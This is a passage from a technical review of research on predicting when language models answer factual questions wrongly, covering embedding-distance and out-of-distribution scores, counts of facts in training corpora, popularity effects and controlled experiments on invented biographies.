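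Kamath and colleagues compared several ways of choosing which questions to answer. The simplest used the probability that BERT assigned to its own answer. Two others used a separate classifier, either an error predictor, which learned whether BERT's answer was right, or an outlier detector, which learned whether a question came from SQuAD. These two classifiers were of the same type and differed only in the labels they learned from. Both took the same seven inputs (the length of the passage, the length of the answer and BERT's five highest probabilities) and learned from the same examples, a mixture of SQuAD and a foreign collection other than the one in the test.

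| Basis for abstaining | Coverage at 80% accuracy | Coverage at 90% accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Outlier detector | 37.9% | 14.3% |
| BERT's own probability | 48.2% | 21.1% |
| Error predictor | 56.1% | 29.4% |
| Perfect score (every right answer ranks above every wrong one) | 74.9% | 66.6% |

The outlier detector did worst because it predicts where a question comes from rather than whether BERT will answer it correctly. A system that rejects every question from outside SQuAD rejects the 39% of them that BERT would have answered correctly, and it still answers the 19% of SQuAD questions that BERT gets wrong.

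The detector must also have been bad at recognising foreign questions, perhaps because it had learned from a different foreign collection. A detector that recognised them perfectly, but had no other information, would let the system answer every SQuAD question, which is half the test, at 81% accuracy. The system could then add foreign questions amounting to about 1% of the test before accuracy fell to 80%. Its coverage would be about 51%, which is higher than with BERT's own probability but lower than with the error predictor. The real detector reached only 37.9%, which therefore understates what a good detector could do at the 80% target. At the 90% target, even a perfect detector would be useless, because it could not raise accuracy above the 81% that BERT achieves on SQuAD.

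Information about the source helped when the error predictor could combine it with other evidence. Passage length differs greatly between the collections, and removing it from the inputs cut the error predictor's coverage from 56.1% to 51.7%. BERT's probabilities needed correcting for the source. When BERT gave its answer a probability of 60%, the answer was right about 80% of the time on SQuAD but only about 45% of the time on foreign questions, so a system that relied on the probability alone would answer too many foreign questions.

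Kamath and colleagues also tested a case close to the familiar but unknown one. A later version of SQuAD adds questions that the passage does not answer, written to look much like the others. A model trained on the original version gets all of them wrong, because it always picks some words from the passage. Neither BERT's probability nor the error predictor was much good at flagging these questions. They scored 53.1 and 54.0 out of 100, while giving the most common verdict every time would have scored 48.9. An outlier detector would presumably have done no better, since these questions closely resemble the ones in the training data.

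This study is limited evidence about distance for two reasons. Its detector was a classifier that did not use embeddings, and the passages supplied the facts, so BERT's errors came mostly from misreading them rather than from gaps in stored knowledge.

### Recognising a foreign text and predicting a bad summary

In 2022, Ren and colleagues tested an embedding distance on summarisation and translation. Their summarisation model, PEGASUS, was fine-tuned on BBC news, and they used the relative Mahalanobis distance to separate BBC articles from other texts. This worked almost perfectly for very different kinds of text, with an AUROC of 0.998 for personal stories from Reddit and 0.999 for casual chat dialogues. Articles from CNN and the Daily Mail were harder to tell from BBC ones, with an AUROC of 0.828.

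Those figures are for the input distance, which uses the embedding of the text to be summarised. Ren and colleagues also computed an output distance, which measures how far the embedding of the model's summary lies from the embeddings of human-written BBC summaries. They then paid workers to rate 100 of the model's summaries from each of four collections on a scale from 1 to 5, with three ratings per summary.

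The table gives Kendall's rank correlation between each score and the ratings. Ignoring ties, this is the share of pairs the score puts in the right order minus the share it puts in the wrong order. It is 1 for a perfect ranking and 0 for no relation. A positive value here means higher scores go with worse summaries. Perplexity, the third score, measures how improbable the summary is under the model.

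| Texts | Average rating | Input distance | Output distance | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BBC news (training domain) | 3.49 | 0.015 | 0.053 | 0.256 |
| CNN and Daily Mail | 3.12 | −0.033 | 0.177 | 0.186 |
| Reddit stories | 2.25 | 0.017 | 0.214 | 0.081 |
| Chat dialogues | 1.88 | 0.133 | 0.314 | 0.068 |
| All four together | | 0.336 | 0.385 | 0.300 |

The input distance had almost no relation to quality among BBC articles, CNN articles or Reddit stories. With only 100 summaries per collection, chance can easily produce a correlation of 0.13 in either direction, so even the value for dialogues is borderline. Yet across all four collections the correlation was 0.336, higher than perplexity's.

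The output distance did better, and this is the study's strongest result for distance. Its correlation was 0.314 among the dialogues, where perplexity was nearly useless, and this was well beyond chance. Ren and colleagues suggest that this is because bad summaries, such as repeated or irrelevant text, look very different from human-written ones. In an extreme case, the model summarised a CNN story about a man who fled from police into a creek as "All images are copyrighted."

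That result supports a different claim from the one used to justify abstaining on unfamiliar prompts. A large output distance means the model has already written something strange. It could catch a garbled summary, but there is little reason to expect it to flag the answer "Portland" to a question about Brenda Johnston's birthplace, because that answer looks just like a correct answer to a question about someone else.

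Perplexity and distance also failed in different cases, so combining them helped. Ren and colleagues added together each summary's percentile ranks for perplexity and output distance, and the correlation over all texts rose to 0.415. Among BBC articles it was 0.250, about the same as for perplexity alone.

### How pooling produces a correlation

Simple arithmetic can produce a gap like the one between 0.015 and 0.336. Suppose a test has 100 near questions and 100 far ones, and a model answers 80% of the near questions and 40% of the far questions correctly. These accuracies are close to BERT's in the study by Kamath and colleagues. Suppose too that the distance score ranks every far question above every near one but orders the questions within each group at random.

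Within either group, the score's AUROC for detecting wrong answers is 0.50. For the pooled test, the AUROC depends on how much more common far questions are among the wrong answers than among the right ones:

$$\text{AUROC} = \frac{1}{2} + \frac{1}{2}\Bigl[P(\text{far}\mid\text{wrong}) - P(\text{far}\mid\text{right})\Bigr]$$

Of the 80 wrong answers, 60 (75%) are far from the training data, compared with 40 of the 120 right answers (33%), so the AUROC is about 0.71. A paper could report this as a respectable result for hallucination detection, even though the score only identifies which group a question belongs to.

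The AUROC also depends on the mix of near and far questions that the researchers chose. With 190 near questions and 10 far ones, at the same accuracies, it drops to about 0.56. A benchmark in which half the questions are far makes distance look more useful than it would be in a service where one question in twenty is far. Whatever the mix, no threshold on this score can be expected to raise accuracy on the answered questions above 80%.

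Group membership is still useful. A developer who expects many foreign prompts and wants fewer errors would benefit from rejecting the far group, if losing its correct answers is acceptable. But the pooled figure isn't evidence that distance detects what the model doesn't know about a particular question.

Ren and colleagues' data also suggest that recognising the source and predicting quality are separate tasks. They trained a simple classifier to separate the embeddings of BBC articles from those of general web text. It was much better than the relative Mahalanobis distance at recognising CNN and Daily Mail articles (AUROC 0.997 against 0.828). But over all four collections, its score correlated less with the quality ratings than the distance did (0.233 against 0.336). The classifier gave news from other publishers about the same scores as Reddit stories and dialogues, even though the model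 summarised that news nearly as well as the BBC's. The distance for other publishers' news fell between that for BBC articles and that for Reddit stories and dialogues, as did the quality of the summaries.

### Legal texts that were foreign in name only

For translation, Ren and colleagues trained a model on a standard English–French collection and tested it on several others, including legal texts, the Koran, software documents and film subtitles. Sentences were again labelled "foreign" according to the collection they came from. On the legal texts, the relative Mahalanobis distance had an AUROC of 0.389 as a detector of foreign text. This is below 0.5, so the legal sentences tended to get lower distance scores than unseen sentences from the training collection.

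The model translated the legal texts better than any other collection. They scored 0.781 on BLEURT, an automatic measure of translation quality that runs from 0 to 1, compared with 0.674 for fresh sentences from the training collection. Ren and colleagues looked for an explanation in the wording and found that 48.8% of the distinct words in a sample of the legal texts also occurred in a sample of the training data, the highest share for any of the test sets.

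This would usually count as a failed detection, but a system that used the distance to decide when to translate would have been right to translate the legal texts. The problem was the label, as it may have been when Li and colleagues counted accepting SNLI examples as a failure. Some published failures of distance methods may therefore be successes if the goal is correct output.

The distance score separated a collection of 2014 news texts from the training collection with an AUROC of 0.798, yet translations of the news texts had a better BLEURT score (0.731) than those of fresh sentences from the training collection. A strict distance threshold would have withheld many good translations. The other results mostly fit the assumption that more distant texts are translated worse, at least when whole collections are compared. The Koran, subtitles and software texts were all far from the training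 data and badly translated. Within individual collections, the rank correlation between input distance and quality ranged from −0.071 to 0.197. With all collections pooled, it was only 0.195, compared with 0.286 for perplexity.

### What the question alone gives away

Benchmarks can contain such groups even when every question comes from the same dataset. Seo, Lee and Yeo (2025), in *Quantifying Genuine Awareness in Hallucination Prediction Beyond Question-Side Shortcuts*, measured how well one can predict from the question alone whether a model will answer correctly. They took questions that LLaMA-3-8B had answered and passed them through a sentence encoder, a separate network that turns text into an embedding. The encoder has only 22.7 million parameters, so it can hold very few facts. A classifier then learned to predict from each question's embedding whether LLaMA had answered correctly.

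On five sets of short-answer questions, the classifier's AUROC ranged from 0.67 to 0.83. The classifier had no access to LLaMA's answer, probabilities or internal state, so it could only exploit the fact that some types of question are easier or marked more strictly than others.

Seo and colleagues describe several such shortcuts. In the Mintaka dataset, LLaMA got 73% of the yes-or-no questions right but only 40% of those with numerical answers, so the format alone is a fair guide to correctness. The subject matters too. In ParaRel, which asks about relations such as a person's field of work, accuracy for many relations was close to 0% or 100%. Some of that comes from marking errors. ParaRel lists physics as Daniel Bernoulli's field, so a model gets no credit for answering "mathematics", although he worked in both. While the answer key has such errors, a classifier can score well by learning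 to predict "wrong" for every question about fields of work.

To remove part of this advantage, they rearranged ParaRel so that the training and test questions came from different domains. The AUROC fell from 0.83 to 0.58. On Mintaka, removing the yes-or-no and numerical questions and separating the topics lowered the AUROC from 0.67 to 0.62.

Little of the classifier's success carried over to new domains, though a signal of fame ought to. This weakens the objection that the encoder's embeddings might encode which names are famous, so that the 0.83 would partly reflect exposure and not just the type of question.

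This is not a test of distance, because the classifier learned from labelled answers which regions of the embedding space were good and which were bad. It does show how a distance score could succeed for an uninteresting reason. If the reference set consisted mainly of yes-or-no questions, numerical questions would probably lie farther away, and they would also have more wrong answers. The distance would then predict errors without reflecting any gap in the model's knowledge. To count as evidence of such a gap, a distance score should beat a classifier that sees only the question, and it should do so on domains that played no part in setting it up. (The same check is needed for hidden-state probes, which are classifiers trained on a model's internal vectors: on the original ParaRel, one of them reached 0.89, just 0.06 more than the sentence encoder.)

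Seo and colleagues also object to benchmarks whose labels do not depend on the model being tested. SelfAware, a dataset meant to test whether models can identify the limits of their knowledge, labels "Do you like to go to the mountains?" unanswerable for every model. A distance score might separate such questions from ordinary factual ones very well, but that would show only that it can detect a style of question.

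### Distances from the model's correct answers

The results so far are for older or small models and use one vector per text. Vazhentsev and colleagues tested two newer models, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B, on eleven datasets of questions and summaries. They scored each method by its prediction–rejection ratio, which is 0 for random rejection. With one averaged embedding per text, Mahalanobis distance and related measures mostly scored near or below 0. The exception was GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, where the model's own probability still scored higher.

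They then changed the method in three ways. First, they measured distance token by token, which usually helped, especially with vectors from the network's middle layers. Second, they fitted the reference cloud only to the model's good answers. This change by itself raised the ratio by 0.2 to 0.3 on two datasets, one of medical questions and one of common misconceptions. Third, they collected the distances from all the layers and trained a linear regression to predict answer quality from them.

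These changes add a good deal of supervision. The developer needs prompts from the task, the model's answers to them, and a grade for each answer. The developer uses the grades first to select the reference cloud and then to fit the regression. On most datasets, a few hundred graded answers did nearly as well as several thousand. The regression can give some distances a negative weight, so its success does not show that answers get worse as distance grows.

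The table shows the ratio for Llama 3.1 8B on five question sets, using the relative Mahalanobis version of the distances.

| Question set | Distances only | Model's probability only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA (trivia) | 0.394 | 0.687 | 0.702 |
| CoQA (questions about a passage) | 0.324 | 0.450 | 0.419 |
| SciQ (science) | 0.542 | 0.582 | 0.542 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 0.606 | 0.380 | 0.642 |
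| MMLU (multiple-choice exams) | 0.504 | 0.405 | 0.816 |

On mathematics and multiple-choice exams, the distances were better than the model's probability, and on MMLU the combination was far better than either alone. The method adds 5–8% to the running time, while methods that compare several sampled answers add more than 300%. On TriviaQA, which is the closest of the five to a plain test of stored facts, the distances alone were much worse than the probability, and adding them to it improved the ratio by only 0.015.

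Vazhentsev and colleagues also trained the regression on every dataset except the one being tested. On the questions about misconceptions, the combined score fell from 0.353 to 0.122, below the 0.277 of the model's probability alone. On MMLU it fell from 0.816 to 0.681, still well above the probability's 0.405. Another way of combining the scores scored higher, with 0.283 on the misconception questions and 0.770 on MMLU. So some of what the regression learned carried over to new tasks, though one could not have known in advance which ones.

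### Neighbours with known labels

The similarity-distance-magnitude approach uses labels more directly, because it counts the nearest labelled neighbours that the model classified correctly. In Schmaltz (2025), *Similarity-Distance-Magnitude Activations*, a small added network learns a new embedding from labelled examples, and the method searches for neighbours in that embedding. It then uses a second labelled set to find a region where accuracy meets a target for each label. The system answers inside that region and abstains elsewhere.

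The first test was to classify film reviews as positive or negative, with about 18,000 labelled reviews for training and calibration. With Phi-3.5, a model of 3.8 billion parameters, and a target of 95%, the system accepted about two thirds of new reviews and got 99% of those right. Given short social media posts instead, it accepted fewer than 2% and classified all of those correctly. Without the added network, Phi-3.5 gave its answer a probability of at least 95% on 96% of the same posts, and 78% of those answers were right. That is too low for a user who needs 95% accuracy, but it also means that most of the system's abstentions withheld a correct answer, which is the false alarm in the two-by-two table.

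The second test dealt more directly with factual knowledge. The system had to judge whether single sentences were true or false, after learning from about 6,000 labelled ones. The 245 test sentences came from a language model and looked similar to the training sentences, but earlier classifiers had been less accurate on them. At the 95% target, the version with Phi-3.5 accepted 12% of the sentences and judged all of those correctly. With the larger Mixtral 8x7B, the procedure found no region that met the target, so the system rejected every sentence. At a target of 94%, the Mixtral version accepted 19% and judged 96% of those correctly.

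Schmaltz also tried a version that leaves out the count of correct neighbours and keeps the distances to the training examples and to the decision boundary. On the calibration sentences with Phi-3.5, that version assigned at least 95% confidence to only 15% of its answers, and 99% of those were right. Including the count raised the share to 60%, with 98% right. Some of the increase occurs because a high count makes every confidence more extreme. But accuracy barely fell, so the high confidence was justified for most of the additional answers. Without the count, the system had abstained on many sentences for which its answer was right.

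The method requires a task with a fixed set of labels and thousands of labelled examples. It measures distance to those examples, not to the data from which Phi-3.5 or Mixtral learned its facts. A developer checking true-or-false claims in one field could meet these requirements. Someone running a chatbot that answers arbitrary questions could not apply the method directly, but they could reduce the problem to a yes-or-no judgement on each answer and label a sample of answers.

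### Distance from a competing token

*From Out-of-Distribution Detection to Hallucination Detection* (Liu, Pourreza and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that needs almost no labels. It treats each step of text generation as a classification over all the tokens in the vocabulary and adapts two OOD detectors designed for image classifiers.

At each step, a language model computes a final vector z. Every token c has a weight vector w and usually a bias b, and the token with the highest value of w·z + b is the model's first choice, written ĉ here. The first detector measures how far z would have to move before another token drew level:

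$$D(z, c) = \frac{(w_{\hat c} - w_c)^{\top} z + (b_{\hat c} - b_c)}{\lVert w_{\hat c} - w_c \rVert}$$

The first detector averages this distance over the competing tokens, divides the result by the distance from z to a central point, and then averages over the steps of the answer. The second detector measures how closely the direction from that central point to z matches the weight vector of the leading token. A low value on either detector is a warning sign.

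The boundary score differs from distance to the training data, and the two can rank the same vectors in opposite orders. For example, two tokens might have weight vectors (1, 0) and (0, 1), with no biases and the central point at (0, 0). For z = (3, 1), the distance to the boundary is 2/√2, or 1.41, and dividing by the length of z gives a final score of 0.45. For z = (30, 0), the distance is 21.2 and the final score is 0.71. If all the reference texts had vectors near (3, 1), a nearest-neighbour rule would reject the second vector as an outlier, but the boundary score would rate it as more reliable than the first.

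In the original image version, the central point is the average vector of the training data. Liu and colleagues could not compute that for a language model, so they replaced it with the point at which the values of all the tokens vary least. One can calculate this point from the model's weights, and for Llama-3.2-3B it is zero, so the formula no longer uses the training data. When the researchers instead used the average vector of the training questions from CSQA, a test of common sense, the second detector's AUROC for wrong answers fell from 0.661 to 0.628, slightly below the 0.632 of perplexity. This is one small comparison, and those questions are a poor stand-in for a pretraining corpus, but the result does not support the idea that the detector worked because it measured closeness to reference data.

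On CSQA and two sets of mathematics problems, the detectors had AUROCs of 0.66 to 0.78 with Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen-2.5-7B, compared with 0.62 to 0.73 for perplexity. They used labelled questions only to choose how many competing tokens to include in the first detector. Including the whole vocabulary made labelled questions unnecessary and lowered the AUROC by at most about 0.01. The detectors added around 2% to the running time.

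This is a good result for methods borrowed from OOD detection, but it supports using confidence more than using unfamiliarity. The SNGP paper criticised reliance on the decision boundary because it can leave a network confident about unfamiliar inputs. The new detectors share that weakness in principle, and tests made up of ordinary reasoning questions are unlikely to expose it. Liu and colleagues also report that their detectors' advantage can shrink on TriviaQA, where right and wrong answers are often only a few tokens long. Vazhentsev and colleagues' distances added little there too, so both methods have helped least on short factual questions, where a model's errors most often come from not knowing the fact.

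## Studies that search the training corpus

Distance scores helped least on short factual questions, perhaps because embeddings are a poor measure of what the training data covers. Researchers with access to the corpus can count occurrences instead, but they have to decide what to count. One example is the question of where Brenda Johnston was born. The phrase "was born in the city of" occurs many times in any large web crawl, and the name "Brenda Johnston" probably occurs too, since many women share it. But the crawl may not contain a sentence that links this particular Johnston to her birthplace, so counting the phrase or the name would not show whether a model was trained on the fact.

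### Documents that mention both question and answer

Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2022), in *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, estimated how often facts appear in training text. They ran an entity linker, a program that identifies the people, places and things a text mentions, over 2.1 terabytes of text from five public collections. For the question "In what city was the poet Dante born?", they counted every document that mentions both Dante and Florence as relevant. They then checked whether models did better on questions with a larger number of relevant documents.

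Kandpal and colleagues found that language models answered questions correctly much more often when the training data contained more relevant documents. BLOOM-176B, a large open model of the time, answered 25% of TriviaQA questions correctly when there were about ten relevant documents, and more than 55% when there were about 10,000. People who had the background text in front of them did best on the questions with the fewest relevant documents, which suggests that those questions are not simply harder. The researchers also trained a 4.8-billion-parameter model on C4, then removed the documents relevant to a sample of questions, about 30% of the corpus, and trained it again from scratch. The second model did far worse on questions that had originally had many relevant documents, which is good evidence that seeing relevant documents in training causes a model to learn the answers. Both models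 did badly on questions with few relevant documents.

The count of relevant documents is crude. In a hand check of 300 documents counted as relevant, only 33% contained enough information to answer the question, and another 27% contained something useful. Kandpal and colleagues also dropped every question with no relevant documents, because a count of zero probably meant that the entity linker had failed. Their curves therefore cover rare and common facts but not facts missing from the corpus.

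Even so, the number of relevant documents is an unreliable guide to whether a model will answer a single question correctly. With ten relevant documents, a quarter of the answers were right, and with 10,000, up to 45% were wrong. A system that abstained below some count would have withheld many correct answers and still given many wrong ones.

The number of documents that name a question's subject also predicted accuracy, because subjects that are named more often also appear with the answer more often. Among questions whose subject and answer appeared together in fewer than five documents, the subject's own count was unrelated to accuracy.

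The counts for TriviaQA facts in the five collections had rank correlations of 0.87 to 0.97 with each other, so researchers who can't see a model's real training data can use another large collection as a good substitute when counting facts. This may not hold for distance scores, which usually rely on a much smaller reference set.

### Fame as a substitute for counting

The entity linking took three weeks on a machine with 128 processor cores. In *When Not to Trust Language Models*, Mallen, Asai and colleagues (2022) used a measure that takes less computation, the monthly page views of the Wikipedia article on each question's subject. They built PopQA, a set of 14,000 questions covering 16 kinds of relation, such as a person's occupation or a film's director, and tested ten models on it. The strongest, a version of GPT-3, answered 35% of all questions correctly but only 19% of the 4,000 about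 the least popular subjects. The correlation between a subject's popularity (on a logarithmic scale) and a correct answer ranged from about 0.1 for a small model to about 0.4 for GPT-3.

The effect of popularity also depended on the kind of relation. Accuracy rose steadily with popularity on questions about directors. On questions about which country something is in, accuracy was high regardless of popularity, apparently because models could often guess the country from the name.

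Mallen and colleagues used popularity to decide when the model should look up the answer in Wikipedia or elsewhere, with a separate threshold for each kind of relation. The best version raised GPT-3's accuracy to 46.5%, 5.3 points above the best method that treated all questions alike. This is a sensible use of a weak signal, because searching needlessly usually does less harm than needlessly declining to answer.

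Page views are also a loose substitute for exposure. *Popular Knowledge Propagates More Errors in LLM Knowledge Updating* (2026) compared them with how often an entity's name occurs in 200,000 Wikipedia articles and found a correlation of only about 0.34. *LMEnt* (2025), which introduces tools for tracing knowledge back to pretraining data, found that the number of passages containing both subject and answer tracked PopQA accuracy more closely than page views did. *Tracing Multilingual Factual Knowledge Acquisition in Pretraining* (2025) found that a fact's frequency in the corpus strongly predicted whether OLMo, a model with public training data, recalled it. This held across languages and from early in training.

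### Rare facts in newer models

Kandpal and colleagues estimated that a BLOOM model would need more than a quintillion parameters to match people on questions with fewer than 100 relevant documents. Later results suggest that this estimate was too high, although they come from a different benchmark. In tests by Calderon and colleagues, the share of facts that Google's Gemma 3 models had not encoded fell from 85% at 1 billion parameters to 23% at 27 billion, and frontier models had encoded nearly all the facts.

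In frontier models, the fame effect is mostly a gap in recall. For Gemini 3 Pro, this gap narrowed from 21.4 to 12.5 points when the model reasoned before answering. Reasoning does not change the corpus count or the prompt's distance from the training data.

An entity's popularity can also affect how much a model says about it more than how often the model is wrong. *Beyond Questions* (2026) sorted entities into three groups by the number of statements about them in Wikidata, a public database of facts. From the least to the most popular group, GPT-5.4's recall, the share of the known facts that it gave, rose from 24% to 39%. Its precision, the share of its statements that were correct, hardly changed (76%, 75% and 79%), so an entity's obscurity was almost no help in predicting whether a particular statement was false. DeepSeek V3.2's precision rose from 51% to 63%, so the pattern depends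 on the model.

### Counting phrases

Entity counts do not cover questions that name no entity, such as who said "I think, therefore I am". *Measuring the Impact of Lexical Training Data Coverage on Hallucination Detection* (Zhang, Gotti and colleagues, 2025) counted n-grams instead, which are runs of n consecutive tokens. The study used RedPajama-INCITE, a family of models with 3 and 7 billion parameters whose developers published the 1.3-trillion-token training corpus. An index of the whole corpus let the researchers look up any run of tokens quickly.

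For each question they took all the runs of one to five tokens and averaged their counts. They did the same for runs of one or two tokens in the model's answer, and also counted the whole answer as a single string. GPT-4o picked out key phrases from the question, which they counted separately. A second score measured how predictable each run was from its own beginning. Apart from a tiny constant that prevents division by zero, it is

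$$S = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{g}\log\frac{\text{count}(g)}{\text{count}(g^{-})}$$

where N is the number of runs, g is a run of n tokens and g⁻ is the same run without its last token.

Averaging raw counts gives little weight to the rarest part of a question, which is often the part that decides whether the model knows the answer. One of the paper's examples is a question about who wrote the *Communist Manifesto*, published on 21 February 1848. The paper lists counts for five of the question's three-token runs. "Manifesto", which the model splits into three tokens, occurs about 1.6 million times and supplies 94% of the total for the five. The run "21, 1848" occurs fewer than 5,000 times and supplies 0.3%. For Johnston, the stock phrase would also outweigh the name.

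The table shows the results for the 7-billion-parameter model. An answer counts as correct only if it exactly matches a reference answer. The last two columns give the accuracy of a small decision tree that classifies answers as right or wrong, on test sets with equal numbers of right and wrong answers.

| Question set | Question counts alone (AUROC) | Tree with answer probability | Tree with counts added |
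|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA (trivia) | about 0.6 | 77.3% | 78.1% |
| NQ-Open (open questions) | about 0.6 | 58.8% | 72.7% |
| CoQA (questions about a passage) | no measurable relation | 71.2% | 72.8% |

Used alone, question counts predicted correctness only weakly on the two datasets that test stored facts, and they were useless on CoQA, where the passage supplies the answer. Answer counts had a more complicated relation to correctness. Very frequent outputs were often wrong, because many were stock text. On CoQA, frequent answers were much more likely to be right under exact matching, but less clearly so under a more lenient marking rule. Short, common answers are easier to match word for word, which may explain part of that effect.

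The large gain on NQ-Open probably overstates how much the counts help. A simple threshold on the model's probability reached 64.2%, so the tree without counts was a poor baseline. The accuracies for this set are all multiples of 1/165, which suggests only about 33 test questions in each of five runs. The tree with counts also received the probability of the question itself, so the counts may not account for the whole gain. Some of the improvement came from catching formatting failures. One branch of the tree isolated 57 wrong outputs, and in the three examples that Zhang and colleagues print, the model had produced the marker that introduces a new question instead of an answer. The second score, which uses predictability, did not improve the same small tree on any of the three sets.

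The study's best evidence against using phrase exposure to test knowledge is that many phrases never appear in the corpus. Its 1.3 trillion tokens do not include 44% of the five-token runs in NQ-Open questions or 32% of those in TriviaQA questions. Many of the missing runs are ordinary, such as "asked king to send him". A model that abstained whenever a question contained an unseen phrase would answer almost no questions.

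### Wrong answers about covered facts

Researchers can also start with a false statement and search the corpus for its source. Ravichander, Ghela and colleagues (2025), in *HALOGEN*, collected about 150,000 responses from 14 models and traced some of the errors to public corpora. They distinguish errors where the corpus contained the correct fact, errors where it contained the false claim or text that resembles it out of context, and errors where it contained neither. The first two categories can overlap.

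In one test, models were wrong about which colleges US senators had attended. Ravichander and colleagues examined 500 instances and looked for a Wikipedia article with the correct college. For the Llama models, they describe the correct information as "commonly present" in C4, but they plot the counts without stating a percentage. The models therefore often got facts wrong that the corpus covers, and measuring their exposure to the senator's name would not have flagged these errors.

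Invented software packages show a different problem, in which a name appears in the corpus but does not belong to a package that can be installed. When models wrote programs that imported packages missing from the official Python index, between 38% and 72% of the distinct invented names turned up in the corpora. Some were files inside someone's own project, some were obsolete, and others were parts of a larger package. The lowest figure, 28 of 73 names, is for OLMo, the only model in this comparison whose actual training data Ravichander and colleagues could search. The other figures come from stand-in corpora and small samples, so the true shares are uncertain.

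Some errors involved unfamiliar combinations. When asked about the famous meeting between Friedrich Nietzsche and James Watt, some models described one, although the two men never lived at the same time. In a sample of such errors, the two names in each question rarely appeared in the same document. Counting how often the names appear together would give a useful warning in these cases, even though the count for each name alone would be reassuring.

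A model can misstate a fact even when the prompt contains it. Ravichander and colleagues checked 100 false statements in news summaries by the more reliable models and found that 83% distorted something in the article, while the other 17% brought in outside information.

### When a common association displaces a rarer one

Even when the corpus contains the right fact, a model may answer with a more common association. *The Law of Knowledge Overshadowing* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model that named Kim Jong Un when asked for a famous singer in North Korea. The association between North Korea and its leader overrode the word "singer".

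To measure the effect, they trained models from scratch on artificial strings of tokens, all of them "true" by construction. Each string combined a shared part with a short distinguishing part and an answer. One version of the distinguishing part appeared m times and led to answer A. A rarer version appeared n times and led to answer B. The hallucination rate R is how often the model gave A to the rarer version, divided by how often it correctly gave A to the common one. Over ratios from 2:1 to 100:1, this rate rose in a straight line with the logarithm of the ratio:

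$$R = \alpha \log\frac{P}{P_c}, \qquad P = \frac{m}{n}$$

where α and P_c are constants fitted to the data. The rate also rose with model size and with the length of the text around the distinguishing part.

The formula uses only the ratio, so it predicts the same error rate for an association that occurs 10 times against a rival's 1,000 as for one that occurs 10,000 times against a rival's million. A fact with 10,000 supporting texts could therefore be as vulnerable to error as one with ten. The line must flatten eventually, because a model can't give the common answer more than 100% of the time, and artificial strings are very different from real facts. But the fitted lines also predicted the error rates of models fine-tuned on ordinary sentences, with an average relative error of 8%, so the effect also occurs outside artificial strings.

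Models show the same tendency on real questions, with exceptions. In *Popular but Wrong*, Ni, Bi and colleagues (2025) asked six models about the directors of films, the performers of songs and the birthplaces of basketball players. They measured an entity's popularity by the number of Wikipedia language editions that cover it. When ChatGPT got a player's birthplace wrong, the typical wrong city had articles in 186 languages and the correct one in 75. Its wrong answers were also repetitive, with only 13% distinct. "Portland" for Brenda Johnston would fit this pattern. For films, however, the typical wrong director was much less popular than the right one (5 language editions against 21), so a preference for famous answers can't explain every error.

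Newer models still make errors of this sort. Hu, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate*, wrote 2,925 descriptions that each fit two similar scientists except for one added fact, which ruled out one of them. Given only the two names and the description, GPT, Claude, Gemini and DeepSeek models chose the wrong scientist in 2.5% to 37% of cases. Hu and colleagues also asked the models about the decisive fact for each scientist separately. In 36% to 80% of the errors, depending on the model and how much it reasoned, the model answered both questions correctly.

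GPT-5.2, with more reasoning, was wrong 8.2% of the time when the wrong scientist was the more famous of the two and 13.5% of the time otherwise, so fame alone did not explain the errors. Hu and colleagues suggest that specific links, such as one between a scientist and an award, mislead the models. Without access to the training data, they could not check whether those links were the more frequent ones. Their results show that models can fail on facts they know, but don't show that frequency is the reason.

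Association can make some errors more common among famous subjects. Cheang and colleagues found that errors based on real associations occurred in 1% of responses about the least viewed subjects and 14% of responses about the most viewed.

### What distance can reflect, and why a threshold needs more

The embedding of a question most easily reflects the model's exposure to the question's phrases, and the n-gram results suggest that this exposure is only slightly related to correctness. The embedding can also reflect exposure to a name in the question, unless averaging obscures the name's contribution.

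Exposure to the fact is harder to measure, because the question does not contain the answer. A system could embed the question together with the model's answer. But the embedding would have to contain the link between Johnston and the correct city in order to place the false sentence "Johnston was born in Portland" far from the reference texts and the corrected sentence close to them. If the embedding comes from the model itself, this nearly requires the model to know the answer already.

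Ni and colleagues used each signal to decide whether to trust an answer, with a threshold chosen separately for each model and question set. Decisions based on the popularity of the question's subject were right 64.5% of the time. Accuracy was 79.0% with the joint count, which is the number of Wikipedia articles that mention both the subject and the model's answer, and 77.1% with the model's own probability. Combining all the signals raised it to 83.7%. For the basketball players' birthplaces, subject popularity was right only 55.0% of the time, on test sets where random guessing would score 50%. When Ni and colleagues trained on some kinds of question and tested on another, adding the joint count improved decisions by less than one percentage point.

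Even when popularity correlates with correctness across a set of questions, answering only those above a popularity threshold can leave many errors, wherever the threshold is set. Suppose a model gets 350 of 1,000 questions right, about GPT-3's rate on PopQA. Half the questions concern popular subjects, and the model answers 270 of those correctly, compared with 80 of the other half. The correlation between popularity and correctness is then 0.4, as strong as any that Mallen and colleagues report. A system that answers only the popular half is still wrong 46% of the time, and it withholds 80 correct answers. Distance from training data would presumably do worse if it were related to knowledge only through popularity, because it tracks popularity imperfectly.

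Even the count of joint mentions fails for events after the training cutoff, the date at which a model's training data ends. If a country elects a new president a month after the cutoff, a question about who holds the office has ordinary wording and a well-covered subject, and thousands of documents link the country to the previous president. The model's outdated answer would therefore score well on every count in this section. Calderon and colleagues excluded changeable facts from their benchmark, so the high rates of encoding they found don't apply to such questions. A system would do better to recognise that the answer can change and look it up.

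## Controlled experiments with known training facts and changed wording

A search of the training data cannot prove that a fact is absent, because the fact may be worded in a way that the search misses. Researchers avoid this problem by inventing people, training a model on facts about only some of them, and asking it about both groups. They can also reword the question about an invented fact to find out which new wordings the model can answer correctly.

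### Familiar sentences about unknown people

In *How do language models learn facts?* (2025), Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues trained small language models from scratch on computer-generated biographies. Each person has a unique name and six attributes, including a birthplace and an employer, and each attribute appears in a stock sentence such as "James Frida Zhu is a native of Shanghai." No attribute follows from anything else in the data, so the facts are arbitrary in Kalai and Vempala's sense. The standard model learned facts about 64,000 people. The researchers then tested it on 16,000 others, whose biographies used the same stock sentences. As in the Johnston prompt, only the name and the fact were new.

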